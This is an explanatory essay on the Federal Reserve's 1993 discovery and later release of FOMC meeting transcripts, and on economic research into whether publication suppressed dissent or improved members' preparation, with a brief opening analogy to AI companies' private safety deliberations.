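# What the release of Federal Reserve meeting transcripts shows about transparency and deliberation

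## How the Fed's secret transcripts came to be published

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States. It meets in private, but since 1994 the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, has published near-verbatim transcripts of its meetings after a delay of about five years. For most of the seventeen years before that, members did not know that a word-for-word record of their discussions existed. They found out in October 1993, and from then on had reason to think that strangers would one day read what they said. Economists and political scientists have since compared the debates before and after that date to learn how openness affects group deliberation. The same question applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence, which meet in private to discuss whether a model is safe to release. Auditors, regulators or courts may later read the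 records of those meetings.

### The committee and its meetings

The FOMC's main decision is a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Nineteen people sit on the committee when no seat is vacant: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. The US president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them. Each Reserve Bank's directors choose its president, subject to the Board's approval. All nineteen attend and speak, but only twelve vote at a time: the governors, the president of the New York bank, and four of the other eleven presidents, who rotate annually. The committee normally meets eight times a year.

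*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes the settled order that meetings followed under Alan Greenspan, chairman from August 1987 to January 2006. Staff first reported on financial markets. In the economic discussion that came next, staff presented their forecast and took questions, and then each member gave a view of the economy, largely prepared in the preceding weeks. Greenspan said fairly little at this stage. In the policy discussion, a senior staff member laid out several options without recommending one, Greenspan stated which he favoured, and the other members responded. Then they voted. The economic discussion accounts for half of all the words in the transcripts of Greenspan's tenure and the policy discussion for about a fifth. Members could prepare for the policy discussion only up to a point, because they had to react to the Chair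 and to one another. This makes it the natural place to look for reluctance to disagree.

A formal dissent is a vote against the committee's decision, recorded by name. A voiced dissent is disagreement with the Chair's proposal during the discussion, whether or not the member then votes against it. Votes were usually unanimous or nearly so, but members disagreed more often when they spoke. Reserve Bank presidents without a vote that year could object only in the discussion. The vote tallies, which the Fed already published, therefore left out much of the disagreement.

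### From the Memorandum of Discussion to the locked drawers

The Fed had released detailed records of its meetings before 1993. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd 2016), a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, traces the practice to 1964, when Chairman William McChesney Martin, under pressure from the Texas congressman Wright Patman, placed the committee's internal minutes for meetings before 1961 in the National Archives. A five-year delay before release became the norm. From 1967 the detailed account was called the Memorandum of Discussion, a third-person narrative that could run to a hundred pages and attributed views to individual members.

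A lawsuit ended that practice. In 1975 David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, sued for the memoranda of two recent meetings, and a federal court ruled that the Fed had to release their factual parts promptly. Arthur Burns, then chairman, feared that any version of the memorandum would invite further suits, and he persuaded the committee to abolish it in May 1976. The fuller policy record that replaced it relied on phrases such as "a number of members felt". For the January 1977 meeting, the record was 31 pages long, compared with 123 for the memorandum of a year earlier. Paul Volcker, then president of the New York Fed, said he could live without the memorandum, but he worried about the accusation that "we are hiding more than we are revealing". The Supreme Court ruled for the Fed in the Merrill case only after the committee had abolished the memorandum.

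Staff kept taping the meetings because they needed the tapes to write the minutes. They transcribed each recording in full, then recorded over the tape at the next meeting. According to Todd, Burns had told them to keep the transcripts in case the committee ever had to produce memoranda for past meetings after all. The oldest surviving transcript is from 29 March 1976, the meeting at which Burns began to argue for abolishing the memoranda. Nobody reversed his instruction after he left. Stephen Axilrod, the Fed's senior monetary policy staffer until 1986, later recalled that nobody would give him permission to get rid of the transcripts when he asked, with the scandal over President Nixon's tapes still fresh in people's minds. By 1993 the files filled four locked drawers near Greenspan's office. Most committee members thought the published minutes were the only surviving record.

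### Gonzalez and the autumn of 1993

Henry Gonzalez, a Texas Democrat, had chaired the House Banking Committee since 1989 and had criticised the Fed for far longer. The loss of the memorandum particularly troubled him. He also objected to how the public learned of interest-rate decisions. The Fed announced them about six weeks late, yet between March 1989 and May 1993 *The Wall Street Journal* printed a third of them within a week of the meeting. Some of those reports probably came from leaks and others from reporters' shrewd guesses.

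Gonzalez's bill, H.R. 28, would have had the US president appoint the Reserve Bank presidents and required the Fed to announce rate changes within a week. The Texas Observer (1993) reported that it would also have required the Fed to videotape its meetings and release both the tape and a transcript within 60 days. Gonzalez called Greenspan to testify alone on 13 October 1993 and the whole committee to testify on 19 October, and he asked members in advance to describe any notes or records of meetings they knew of.

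The committee prepared by telephone, and on 5 October Greenspan told members how he planned to answer Gonzalez's question about records. He would say that staff recorded the meetings and that the raw materials for writing memoranda still existed for a number of past years. Members either did not follow him or did not see what this implied, and they went on to discuss whether to revive the memorandum. In a second call, on 15 October, he said more plainly that the Fed held "raw, unedited transcripts" going back more than ten years. This time members understood, and Silas Keehn of the Chicago Fed said he would have to rewrite his testimony. Edward Boehne of the Philadelphia Fed, who had attended meetings as a staff member in the 1970s, said the rules were "different from what people have proceeded on" for about fifteen years.

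Greenspan mentioned the transcripts in his opening statement on 19 October, and hardly anybody noticed. *The Wall Street Journal* gave them one sentence near the end of its report. Three days later Christopher Whalen, a newsletter writer who had once worked at the New York Fed, reported that a nearly complete set of verbatim transcripts existed, going back to the Burns years. Gonzalez wrote to Greenspan the same day, asking him not to destroy anything, and on 26 October he announced an inquiry into whether the Fed had tried to mislead Congress. The announcement put the transcripts on front pages across the country.

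The law left the committee few options. Its general counsel, Virgil Mattingly, and its senior economist, Donald Kohn, explained the legal position to members on 12 November. Six requests for the transcripts had already arrived under the Freedom of Information Act, according to their *Public Release of Information About FOMC Meetings* (1993). The act lets agencies withhold deliberations, and Mattingly believed that the Justice Department would defend the Fed if it withheld recent ones. He was less confident about older material. The Clinton administration had just told agencies to presume disclosure, and opponents could cite the committee's former rule of releasing memoranda after five years. Destroying the files was not a solution either, because the National Archives had advised that they appeared to be federal records, which an agency may not discard without the Archives' approval. When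 the committee met on 16 November, Greenspan also warned that Gonzalez could subpoena the older transcripts and publish them himself.

At that meeting the committee agreed to release its old transcripts after five years. Greenspan favoured five years because he expected the Justice Department to support it. Several members resented the decision because their predecessors had spoken in confidence. Governor Lawrence Lindsey, who wanted the transcripts never to come out, called five years his "26th choice". The committee split evenly on whether to produce a lightly edited transcript, a revived memorandum or fuller minutes for future meetings, and postponed that decision after more than three and a half hours. Greenspan persuaded members to leave the recorder running because stopping it then would have looked like a retreat into secrecy.

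The Fed released the first of the old transcripts, about 350 pages from the second half of 1988, in March 1994. A subcommittee then recommended that the Fed keep taping its meetings and release future transcripts after five years too. Hansen and colleagues date that recommendation to July 1994, while Todd dates it to August. The full committee adopted the policy on 2 February 1995. In a separate reform, the committee had begun in February 1994 to announce changes in interest rates on the day it made them.

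### What members knew, and when

Some people knew about the transcripts before October 1993. David Lindsey, a Fed official who took part in the deliberations, names four in his 2003 history of FOMC communication: Boehne, Thomas Melzer of the St Louis Fed, and Governors David Mullins and Wayne Angell. The other evidence about them is thin and mixed. Whalen cited a single unnamed source for the claim that Angell used old transcripts to prepare for meetings. Boehne said on the call of 15 October that he had thought no transcripts existed. Both his statement and Lindsey's account could be true if he had learned of them only shortly before, but his remarks on the call do not settle whether he had. Hansen and colleagues, who rely on Lindsey's history, write only that a few members knew "a bit earlier".

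It is unclear what members expected between November 1993 and February 1995, because the committee had promised to publish transcripts of past meetings but had made no promise about new ones. Hansen and colleagues argue that members essentially assumed their words would become public after five years. That seems a little strong for the first few months. The options before members in November 1993 included ending the taping, and a revived memorandum would have given outsiders names and positions without the exact words.

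Still, the meetings were being taped, and Mattingly and Kohn had warned that the Archives would probably not let the committee discard the resulting records. From March 1994, members could also read in the newspapers what their colleagues had said in 1988. A prudent member would have assumed from November 1993 that outsiders would probably read his or her remarks in some form, and from the summer of 1994 that they would very likely read them word for word.

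### Did Greenspan mislead Congress?

Robert Auerbach, an economist who had worked on the staff of the House Banking Committee, became the best-known advocate of the view that Greenspan misled Congress about the transcripts. In HuffPost's *The Seventeen Year Lie*, the charge is that Greenspan and other officials planned diversionary tactics for the 1993 hearings, and that some sent Congress written statements they knew were false. In the milder account, Greenspan learned of the transcripts late, assumed his colleagues already knew, and disclosed them when the hearings required an answer.

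The Fed's own papers give the critics some support. In late 1992 Gonzalez had written to Greenspan and the other FOMC members. According to *Look Who's Talking Too*, an article critical of the Fed, he asked whether they knew that staff taped and transcribed the committee's meetings for a permanent record. In *Chairman Greenspan's response to Mr. Gonzalez*, Greenspan (1992) replied on 24 December, arguing at length against releasing a "literal record" at any time. He did not mention that staff were already making one. Melzer's answer also opposed any literal record and left the impression that none existed. His answer is hard to defend if he was among those who already knew of the record, but it is not clear when he found out.

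Ten months later, in his prepared testimony of 13 October 1993, Greenspan (1993) warned that releasing a tape or transcript would make meetings "nearly unproductive". He again did not mention that transcripts existed. This time he certainly knew about them, because he had described them to his colleagues eight days before.

The 1992 letter is harder to judge, because Greenspan gave two dates for when he learned of the complete transcripts. On the call of 15 October he told members that he had found out about a year earlier, in "a sort of indirect way". In his 2007 memoir he wrote that he had learned of them only while preparing for the Gonzalez hearing. If the first account is right, he found out close to the time of the letter, perhaps before it. The second would clear him of concealment in 1992, though not on 13 October. A remark made at the time to colleagues, some of them annoyed, is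 probably better evidence than a recollection fourteen years later, but "a year" is too imprecise to establish whether he knew before the letter.

In his opening statement at the hearing of 19 October, which Todd quotes, Greenspan told the House committee about both the tapes and the full transcripts, and said that the secretariat kept the transcripts "under lock and key". Gonzalez wrote three days later that he had been surprised to learn of them from that testimony. The critical account in the Texas Observer (1994) is therefore wrong to say that no witness told the committee about full transcripts or tapes.

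Greenspan's passage on the transcripts did not mention that the files went back to 1976. When Representative Maurice Hinchey asked whether staff taped over the recordings so that no permanent record remained, Greenspan answered that there was no permanent electronic record and that "we obviously do have rough notes". The answer was literally true, but it gave listeners no hint that the notes were seventeen years of near-verbatim text.

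He seems to have planned from the start to disclose something, since he had outlined his answer on 5 October. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Fed's Secretive Decisions Need 'Sunshine'*, a commentary from the same month, reported that some participants in the 15 October call advised "stonewalling" because they had already given the House committee written statements denying that tapes or transcripts existed. Keehn's remark about rewriting his testimony suggests that at least some of those statements were honest mistakes when written. Whether everyone who gave a statement then corrected the record is the part of Auerbach's charge that remains open.

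The staff papers of November 1993 are better explained by institutional reluctance than by conspiracy. They include options to withhold the old transcripts for 30 years and to dispose of the raw versions once an edited text existed, but Mattingly had taken the question of disposal to the Archives. The fairest reading is that Greenspan was evasive on 13 October and perhaps in 1992, and that on 19 October he disclosed the transcripts in a way that made their importance easy to miss.

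### How the Fed edits the transcripts

The published text is close to what members said, though not identical. According to the Fed's note on the series, *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*, the Fed changed how it prepared transcripts at almost the same time as its policy on publishing them. For meetings from 1994 onward, staff produced a transcript from the audio soon after each meeting, edited it lightly for readability, and gave participants several weeks to check it. For earlier meetings, staff had only the old typescripts, made to help write the minutes, and no tapes to check them against. They corrected obvious errors, put missing words in brackets and marked some passages as unintelligible. Members did not review these older texts, and the Fed acknowledges that mistakes remain. The transcripts from the middle of 1988 are particularly poor because of a recording fault.

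Comparisons of speech before and after 1993 should account for the fact that speakers had a chance to tidy their words in only one of the two periods. The changes were light and could hardly explain large shifts in what members talked about, but they matter more for fine measures, such as counts of broken sentences or very short interruptions. In both periods, staff also removed a very small amount of confidential material about foreign officials, businesses and identifiable people, leaving visible gaps. The Fed releases a full calendar year of transcripts at a time, so some are published closer to six years after the meeting than five.

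### Why researchers call it a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied, so researchers can compare behaviour before and after, much as they would in a trial. The events of 1993 come unusually close to this. Outsiders forced the committee to open its records while Greenspan was predicting that publication would stifle discussion. The committee was not trying to fix timid or careless debate among its members. Most members had not expected the change, so what they said up to the autumn of 1993 was not meant for publication. Many of the same people then kept meeting in the same room, under the same chairman and with the same order of business, but now they all knew they were being recorded.

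Hansen and colleagues divide the record at the meeting of November 1993, the first at which every member knew of the transcripts and a proposal to release the old ones was under consideration. A handful of members knew sooner. If they had already begun to guard their words, the debates before November would look more like the debates after it, and researchers would tend to underestimate the effect of publication rather than overestimate it.

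## The case that publication suppresses disagreement

Alan Greenspan gave the best-known version of this argument in 1993, before the Fed had published any transcripts. In testimony that Hansen and colleagues quote, he told the House Banking Committee that FOMC members tried out new ideas on one another, rejected many of them and changed their minds as the evidence came in. He said they could not work this way if they had to worry that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions would soon be made public". He feared that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". If he was right, members should have voiced less disagreement once they knew outsiders would read their words.

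### What Greenspan and Mullins expected

In his prepared testimony of 13 October 1993, Greenspan raised two further objections. With publication, members could no longer mention information that foreign central banks and private firms had given the Fed in confidence, and they would avoid discussing policies that might unsettle financial markets. He thought that a delay before publication would reduce but not remove the second problem, because unconventional ideas could still set off speculation when they came out. At the hearing on 19 October, he said that secrecy helped to protect markets and the economy from speculative shocks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Defends Fed Secrecy* (1993).

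The Fed's eventual policy largely met these two objections. Staff cut confidential material from the transcripts, and five-year-old remarks about the next change in interest rates are of little use to traders. The delay gives less protection to members who care about their reputations. Hansen and colleagues argue that with a five-year delay, publication affects members mainly through career concerns, meaning their interest in what outsiders will conclude about their ability. Members may hope a good reputation will lead to a better job, or may simply enjoy being thought experts. These outsiders could be colleagues elsewhere in the Fed, investors or politicians.

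David Mullins, the Fed's vice chairman, put more weight on how publicity affects a group. In his statement to the House committee on 19 October, Mullins (1993) said deliberation was partly "thinking out loud". Central bankers spend much of their time on unlikely events that would do great damage, and he expected reports of such discussions to dwell on worst cases and differences of opinion that usually had little effect on policy. He thought speakers would start weighing every word. If too many of them spoke for the record instead of to one another, he said, new ideas would not get a proper hearing and the group would settle too quickly on the status quo or the easiest solution. He also thought the real work might move outside the meetings, where fewer people could take part.

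Both men were defending their institution against a bill, and they argued from experience without offering data. The bill would have allowed a delay of only 60 days, much shorter than the five years later adopted. Their testimony is therefore best read as predictions, and the five-year policy is only a weak test of them.

### Why agreeing can protect a reputation

Economists had begun to explain this kind of caution before 1993. In their explanation, people who care whether others think they are able, and who are unsure of their own ability, will be cautious even if they are not timid and do not fear punishment.

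Suppose an able committee member always reads the state of the economy correctly, while a less able one is right half the time. Outsiders do not know which members are able, and members do not know whether they themselves are. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) makes these assumptions in a model of a three-person committee, but two members are enough to show the effect. Two able members will always agree, so if the two disagree, at least one of them must be less able. Before anyone speaks, outsiders believe each member is able with probability *p*. If the two members then agree, and outsiders take their statements at face value, that probability rises to *p*(1 + *p*)/(1 + *p*²). If they disagree, it falls to *p*/(1 + *p*). If *p* is 50 per cent, agreement raises each member's reputation to 60 per cent and disagreement lowers it to 33 per cent.

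Suppose the two members speak in turn. The first says that the economy is weak, but the second has privately concluded that it is strong. The second has no reason to think that he or she is more able than the first and will lose standing by disagreeing, so it is safer to echo the first speaker. If the meeting were private, the second member could disagree without losing standing, because outsiders would see only the final decision.

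This caution deprives the committee of information. When *p* is 50 per cent, each member reads the economy correctly 75 per cent of the time. If three members report honestly and the committee follows the majority, it will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If the second and third members simply repeat the first, it will be right only 75 per cent of the time, no more often than one member alone.

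Swank and colleagues assume that outsiders cannot tell who was right, because monetary policy is hard to judge even in hindsight. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption. If readers of a transcript knew the right answer, the second speaker in this example would gain nothing by conforming, because when two equally reliable opinions conflict, each has an even chance of being correct.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed how people may conform even when the outcome becomes known. It assumed that able people tend to see the same evidence and so make the same mistakes. Observers may then attribute a shared error to bad luck but a lone one to incompetence. This seems to describe economic forecasting fairly well, since a shock can surprise nearly every expert at once. Transcripts strengthen the incentive to conform by showing outsiders each member's position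 as well as the committee's decision.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguished between letting an outsider see what an expert does and letting the outsider see what results from it. In his model, as Swank and colleagues summarise it, the outsider always gains from seeing the results but can lose from seeing the action. An expert who knows others are watching may ignore private information and do whatever an able person would be expected to do. The distinction matters for the Fed because the public could already observe inflation and unemployment, and the transcripts added a detailed record of what each member had argued.

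Some evidence for this account comes from outside central banking. Hansen and colleagues cite Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), who compared new stock analysts with those who had been forecasting company earnings for at least three years. The newcomers, whose ability the market knew less about, kept closer to the consensus. This fits the idea that people with unsettled reputations have the most to lose by standing out, although newcomers might also follow the consensus because they know less.

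### Why some members might disagree more

The prediction can reverse when people know how good they are. An able person with reliable private information will sometimes reach an unexpected conclusion. Outsiders may then treat an unexpected view as a sign of ability, and members who know they are weaker can gain by expressing one too. *Reputational Cheap Talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) connected the two cases. As Hansen and colleagues summarise the result, experts who know nothing about their own ability lean towards what everyone already believes, while experts who know it well may exaggerate their private information to look more confident.

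Levy (2007) applied this reasoning to publicity in *Decision Making in Committees* and found that members who know their own expertise take contrarian positions more often when outsiders can see what each member did. Members may also disagree publicly for a simpler reason, to show loyalty rather than ability. Swank and colleagues describe a model by David Stasavage in which committee members represent outside groups and want to look faithful to them. When those groups are watching, members may posture by proposing whatever their group likes best. A Reserve Bank president might do something similar for an audience in his or her district.

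We therefore cannot predict from theory alone whether publishing the transcripts would reduce or increase disagreement. Both kinds of member could sit on the same committee, and their effects could partly cancel out. It is also unclear which description fits the FOMC better. Its members have had long, successful careers, which suggests that they know their own strengths. But few have set interest rates for long when they join, and even experienced forecasters can find it hard to separate skill from luck.

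### Meade and Stasavage's test

Ellen Meade, an economist, and David Stasavage, a political scientist, were the first to use the events of 1993 to test whether publication suppresses disagreement. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), they modeled how members with career concerns decide whether to voice dissent in private and in public, then looked for a difference between private and public debate in the FOMC's meetings. They found that the decision to release transcripts had made members less willing to offer dissenting opinions.

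Members in their model speak one after another, so the reputational pressure to agree can build as the discussion goes on. The model fits the policy discussion, where members had to react to Greenspan's proposal, better than the economic discussion, where remarks were largely prepared. Swank and colleagues treat statements as prepared in advance. In their model, the same concern for reputation makes members want to hide disagreement, even if they do not speak in sequence.

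The test depended on a dataset that Meade built from the transcripts. It covers all 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and records each member's vote and the policy preference they expressed in discussion. Members did not always state a preference explicitly, so someone had to read the debates and judge what each speaker wanted. A reader can miss a polite objection or mistake a passing doubt for opposition. Such mistakes matter most if members changed how they spoke after 1993, because a more guarded objection is harder to spot.

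The Meade and Stasavage (2004) working paper of the same title reports the result separately for the level of short-term interest rates and for the "bias", a phrase in the committee's instructions to its trading desk that indicated whether the next move was more likely to be up or down. As Greenspan told Congress, the committee often adopted a bias and then made no change. Members could therefore accept the day's interest rate and still object to the signal about the future. Meade and Stasavage found that members were less willing to dissent on both questions, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as a quirk of a few contested rate decisions.

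### Why votes miss most of the disagreement

In *The FOMC*, an article for the St Louis Fed, Meade (2005) measured the gap between what FOMC members said and how they voted. She found that the committee nearly always adopted Greenspan's proposals unmodified and that only 7.5 per cent of votes were formal dissents. She first put the rate of voiced disagreement over short-term interest rates at about 30 per cent. In 2017 she published a correction with lower figures but said that her conclusions still held.

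The US Supreme Court had a similar gap in the late nineteenth century. Meade cites research showing that justices dissented from 9 per cent of official decisions but from 40 per cent of votes in private conference. The Bank of England's rate-setters, who work under a weaker expectation of consensus, have been more willing to dissent openly. Their official dissent rate averaged 17 per cent over the years Meade examined, beginning in mid-1998.

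FOMC members have several reasons to vote for a decision they have just criticised. The discussion may persuade some of them. Others may think a small difference over timing is not worth a public break with the Chair, or may save their dissents for a meeting that matters more. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor in the late 1990s, recalled that there was in effect room for only two dissents at a meeting, so a third member who disagreed would have voted with the majority. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), a summary of more recent work on the transcripts, also describes frequent disagreement and rare formal dissent. It adds that final decisions have historically followed the Chair's preference much more closely than any other member's.

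Another reason to measure candour by speech rather than votes is that members' votes were already public before 1993, and the new policy exposed only the discussion. If publicity makes people hold back, the change should appear first in what they say.

### How large the fall was

The raw counts for voting members give an idea of the size of the change. They cover 32 meetings before 1993 and 32 after it. They leave out 1993 itself, which doesn't fall clearly in either period because members learned of the transcripts late that year.

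| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced dissents | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| Formal dissents | 35 | 13 | −63% |

Voiced dissents fell from an average of 1.5 per meeting to fewer than one. With twelve voters and 32 meetings, there were at most 384 positions in each period, so the rate of voiced dissent fell from roughly 12.5 per cent to 7 per cent. Both figures are far below the 30 per cent in Meade's original article. Unless her correction was very large, the counts must use a narrower definition of dissent. The formal dissents are easier to reconcile, since the 48 over the two periods are a little over 6 per cent of possible votes, close to her 7.5 per cent for all nine years.

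The counts of voiced dissents, 48 before and 27 after, are small. If dissents were independent and nothing had changed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But one member can object at meeting after meeting, and a difficult decision can provoke several objections at once, so the true uncertainty is larger than this calculation implies. The departure of two or three habitual dissenters could account for much of the fall.

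The fall in formal dissents is awkward for the argument. Votes had been public all along, yet formal dissents fell proportionally more than voiced ones, and the ratio of voiced to formal dissents rose from about 1.4 to about 2.1. This can be explained within the theory, since a member who has kept quiet in the discussion would find it odd to vote against the decision a few minutes later, and one who does dissent now leaves a longer record for critics to examine. But the same pattern would appear if members simply had less to disagree about in the mid-1990s than in the years around the 1990–91 recession. Members who objected after 1993 also seem to have been more inclined to say so and then vote with the Chair, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they feared the transcript more than the vote.

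Hansen and colleagues object to before-and-after comparisons because the economy changes over time, and the committee's discussions change with it. Their own study still gives the conformity argument some independent support. They compared newer members with more experienced ones over the same period, reasoning that newer members have more to prove. After 1993, the newer members interjected less in the policy discussion, covered a narrower range of topics and used less dissenting language than their experienced colleagues. A general decline in economic controversy would not obviously affect newer members more than experienced ones.

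### Evidence from the laboratory

An experiment can avoid the problem of a changing economy by giving every group the same kind of task. Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes (2018) did this in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, which Hansen and colleagues cite as experimental evidence of conformity. Participants received private information, which was more accurate for some than for others, and had an incentive to appear accurate to observers. They discussed the information and then voted. The researchers varied how much of this process observers could see, with three levels of openness from secrecy to full disclosure.

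Groups pooled their information less well when observers could see more, both in the discussion and in the vote, and their error rates differed sharply from those of groups that met in secret. Participants under observation still shared more than the researchers' model implied. Some people apparently share what they know even when doing so does not benefit them, and committee members who have worked together for years may do this more often than strangers.

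The experiment makes it more plausible that publicity itself causes people to hold back, which the FOMC counts alone cannot establish. It is less useful for estimating how much people held back at the Fed, because laboratory observers judge participants immediately on a task with a right answer. FOMC transcripts are released five years after the meeting, when readers may still disagree about whether the decision was a good one.

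### Whether the decisions got worse

Greenspan and Mullins predicted that publicity would damage monetary policy. "Monetary policy would suffer, and the economy with it," Greenspan told the House committee. Meade and Stasavage make a narrower claim. They measured how willing members were to dissent, which could fall whether interest-rate decisions improved, worsened or stayed the same.

Objections seldom changed the decision at the meeting where they were raised, because the committee nearly always adopted Greenspan's proposal, so any harm from suppressing them would have had to come more slowly. A Chair who hears fewer doubts in March may bring a less well-tested proposal in May, and an unusual idea that nobody raises cannot win support over several meetings. Such harm is plausible, but a count of dissents would not reveal it.

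If some members had been exaggerating their disagreements to impress their colleagues, the committee lost little when publication led them to stop. The loss is serious only where a member withheld relevant information, and the transcripts cannot show how often that happened because they record only what members said.

Secrecy can distort decisions too. In the model that Swank and colleagues analyse, the three-person committee starts out sceptical of changing interest rates and should change them only if all three members privately favour it. Outsiders who see a change therefore infer that everyone agreed, and they think better of the whole committee. If outsiders initially give each member a 50 per cent chance of being able, a change raises that estimate to 64 per cent, while leaving rates alone lowers it to 46 per cent. Members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes change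 rates when only two of the three favour it, then hide their disagreement. If outsiders can read the discussion, members can't hide the disagreement, so they no longer have this reason to change rates.

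## The case that publication makes members better prepared

A committee member who expects strangers to read the transcript may keep an awkward opinion private, but may also prepare more before speaking. Economists call this extra preparation the discipline effect. Hansen and colleagues looked for it in the FOMC transcripts because earlier studies had concentrated on lost disagreement. They found evidence of both extra preparation and lost disagreement, and judged that the preparation mattered at least as much. The evidence that members prepared more is fairly good, but it is much harder to show that the preparation made up for the disagreement they stopped voicing.

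The broad argument is that people work harder and behave better when they have to account for themselves. Even the European Central Bank, which Hansen and colleagues call the least transparent of the large central banks, has said that public scrutiny "enhances the incentives for the decision-making bodies to fulfill their mandates".

### Why people work harder when others can judge them

In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), the economist Bengt Holmström studied managers who have no bonus to work for but care about their reputation. Employers cannot see a manager's ability or effort, only results, which also depend on luck. Good results make employers think better of the manager and pay more in future, so the manager has a reason to work hard now. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge ability, so it doesn't mislead them. The manager keeps working hard anyway,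 because slacking off would produce disappointing results and make the manager look less able.

FOMC members are in a similar position, since nobody pays them extra for a good forecast. Hansen and colleagues take members' effort to mean mainly the time they spend studying the economy between meetings. Publication matters because transcripts let outsiders judge each member's contribution more accurately than they could from votes alone.

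How much effort this draws out depends on how much one performance can change a person's reputation. The precision of an observation, *h*, is one divided by its variance, so a high value means little noise. *H* is the precision of what outsiders already know about the person. If ability and luck both follow normal distributions, outsiders should take a weighted average of their old estimate and the new observation, with a weight of *h*/(*H* + *h*) on the new observation.

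Suppose outsiders rate a newcomer at 6 out of 10 and then see a performance worth 9, after allowing for the effort they expected. If *H* is 1 and *h* is 0.5, the new observation has a weight of one third, so the rating rises to 7. If publication doubles *h* to 1, the weight becomes one half and the same performance raises the rating to 7.5. Outsiders know much more about a veteran, so one good meeting changes their opinion less.

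| | *H* | Weight when *h* = 0.5 | Weight when *h* = 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Veteran | 5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

A member will keep preparing until the burden of another hour exceeds what it adds to their reputation. When the weight rises, each hour adds more, so both members prepare more. The newcomer's weight increases by about twice as much as the veteran's, and if the burden of each further hour rises steadily, the newcomer's effort also increases by about twice as much. Publication should therefore change the behaviour of newer members more than that of veterans, which researchers can test.

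Hansen and colleagues present this as a general result, but it depends on outsiders already knowing enough about the newcomer. If they knew almost nothing, with *H* at 0.1, even a blurred observation would have a weight of 0.83. Doubling *h* would raise it only to 0.91, about the same increase as the veteran's. The condition probably holds at the Fed, whose members have had long public careers before they join.

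The gap between newcomer and veteran also shrinks if they look further ahead. Today's performance still affects outsiders' opinions two or three periods from now, with weights of *h*/(*H* + 2*h*), *h*/(*H* + 3*h*) and so on. If each period matters 90 per cent as much as the one before and careers never end, publication raises the total by 0.33 for the newcomer and 0.27 for the veteran. A veteran close to retirement has fewer periods left in which to gain, which widens the gap again. The prediction is therefore reasonable, but the difference need not be large in the model. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some of the mathematics in Holmström's paper and found that its results stayed qualitatively the same.

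Holmström concluded that a concern for reputation can help or harm an employer, depending on how closely what improves a reputation matches what the employer needs. At the Fed the match is imperfect, because readers of a transcript see what members said but have to guess how much the members understood. A member can impress those readers by learning more about the economy, or just by sounding well informed.

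### Turning the transcripts into data

Hansen and colleagues began with the transcripts of all 149 meetings of Greenspan's chairmanship, about 5.5 million words, and kept only the discussions of the economy and of policy, which contain 26,645 statements. To study the effect of publication, they used the years 1989 to 1997, roughly four years on either side of the change. Each record in this sample covers one member at one meeting. The main comparison uses only the 19 people serving when the committee learned of the transcripts, who account for 920 of the 1,220 records. It leaves out later members because the Clinton administration was appointing governors with more academic backgrounds in these years, and their arrival could have changed the debate by itself.

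To measure what members talked about, Hansen and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words by how they occur together. Counting chosen words is simpler, but a count can't distinguish "growth" in the whole economy from "growth" in wages. In a topic model, a word can belong to several groups.

In a topic model, each topic is a list of words, each with a probability, and each speech is a mixture of topics. Suppose a speech is 70 per cent about inflation and 30 per cent about trade. If "price" makes up 5 per cent of the words in the inflation topic and 1 per cent in the trade topic, it should make up 3.8 per cent of the speech. The computer works backwards from the word counts in thousands of statements, searching for topics and mixtures that could plausibly have produced them.

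Before running the model, the researchers joined phrases such as "labor market" into single terms, removed common words such as "the", and cut related words like "preferences" and "prefers" down to a shared stem. This left 8,206 stems. They chose 40 topics because the results were easy to interpret, although 70 fitted the text better. They gave the topics names such as inflation, trade and commodity prices for convenience, but the names do not affect the calculations.

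The topics look sensible, since members spent more time on those about productivity and growth when the economy was expanding, and more on those about economic weakness and the financial sector in recessions. The time they spent on fiscal issues also rose and fell with a newspaper-based index of economic policy uncertainty. But a topic model ignores word order and discards small words, so although it is good at finding the subject of a speech, it is poor at finding the speaker's opinion. For example, a member who says inflation is a danger looks much like one who says it is not.

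### From topics to breadth, similarity and dissent

Many of the 40 topics have little to do with disagreement about interest rates. Reserve Bank presidents, for instance, all describe conditions in their regions, whatever policy they prefer. To find the topics that matter for policy, Hansen and colleagues used Meade's record of 1,205 preferences stated by members, each marked as agreement with Greenspan's proposal or as a wish for a lower or higher rate. They kept the topics that best predicted disagreement in either direction, twelve in the economic discussion and ten in the policy discussion. Members spent about a third of each discussion on these topics.

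The researchers measured breadth by squaring the share of time a member gave to each of these topics and adding the squares. A higher score means a narrower contribution. A member who divides time equally among four topics scores 0.25, while one who gives 70 per cent to a single topic and 10 per cent to each of three others scores 0.52.

They measured similarity by comparing each member's mixture of topics with the committee's average, using three formulas. The simplest, the dot product, multiplies each topic's share of the member's mixture by its share of the committee's average and adds the results. They also counted how often members used numbers written in digits and measured how much time members spent on two topics full of data terms.

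Their measure of dissent is less direct. It is the probability that a member agreed with Greenspan, predicted from the mix of topics the member covered in the policy discussion. Members score as likely to have agreed if their mix resembles that of people Meade had recorded as agreeing. This can pick up small shifts that a yes or no would miss, but it could misclassify someone who objected while discussing the usual subjects. Some remarks, such as "I support your recommendation", were too short for the model to analyse. The researchers gave these speakers Greenspan's mix of topics, which is reasonable for someone who has just agreed with him.

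### How the meetings changed on average

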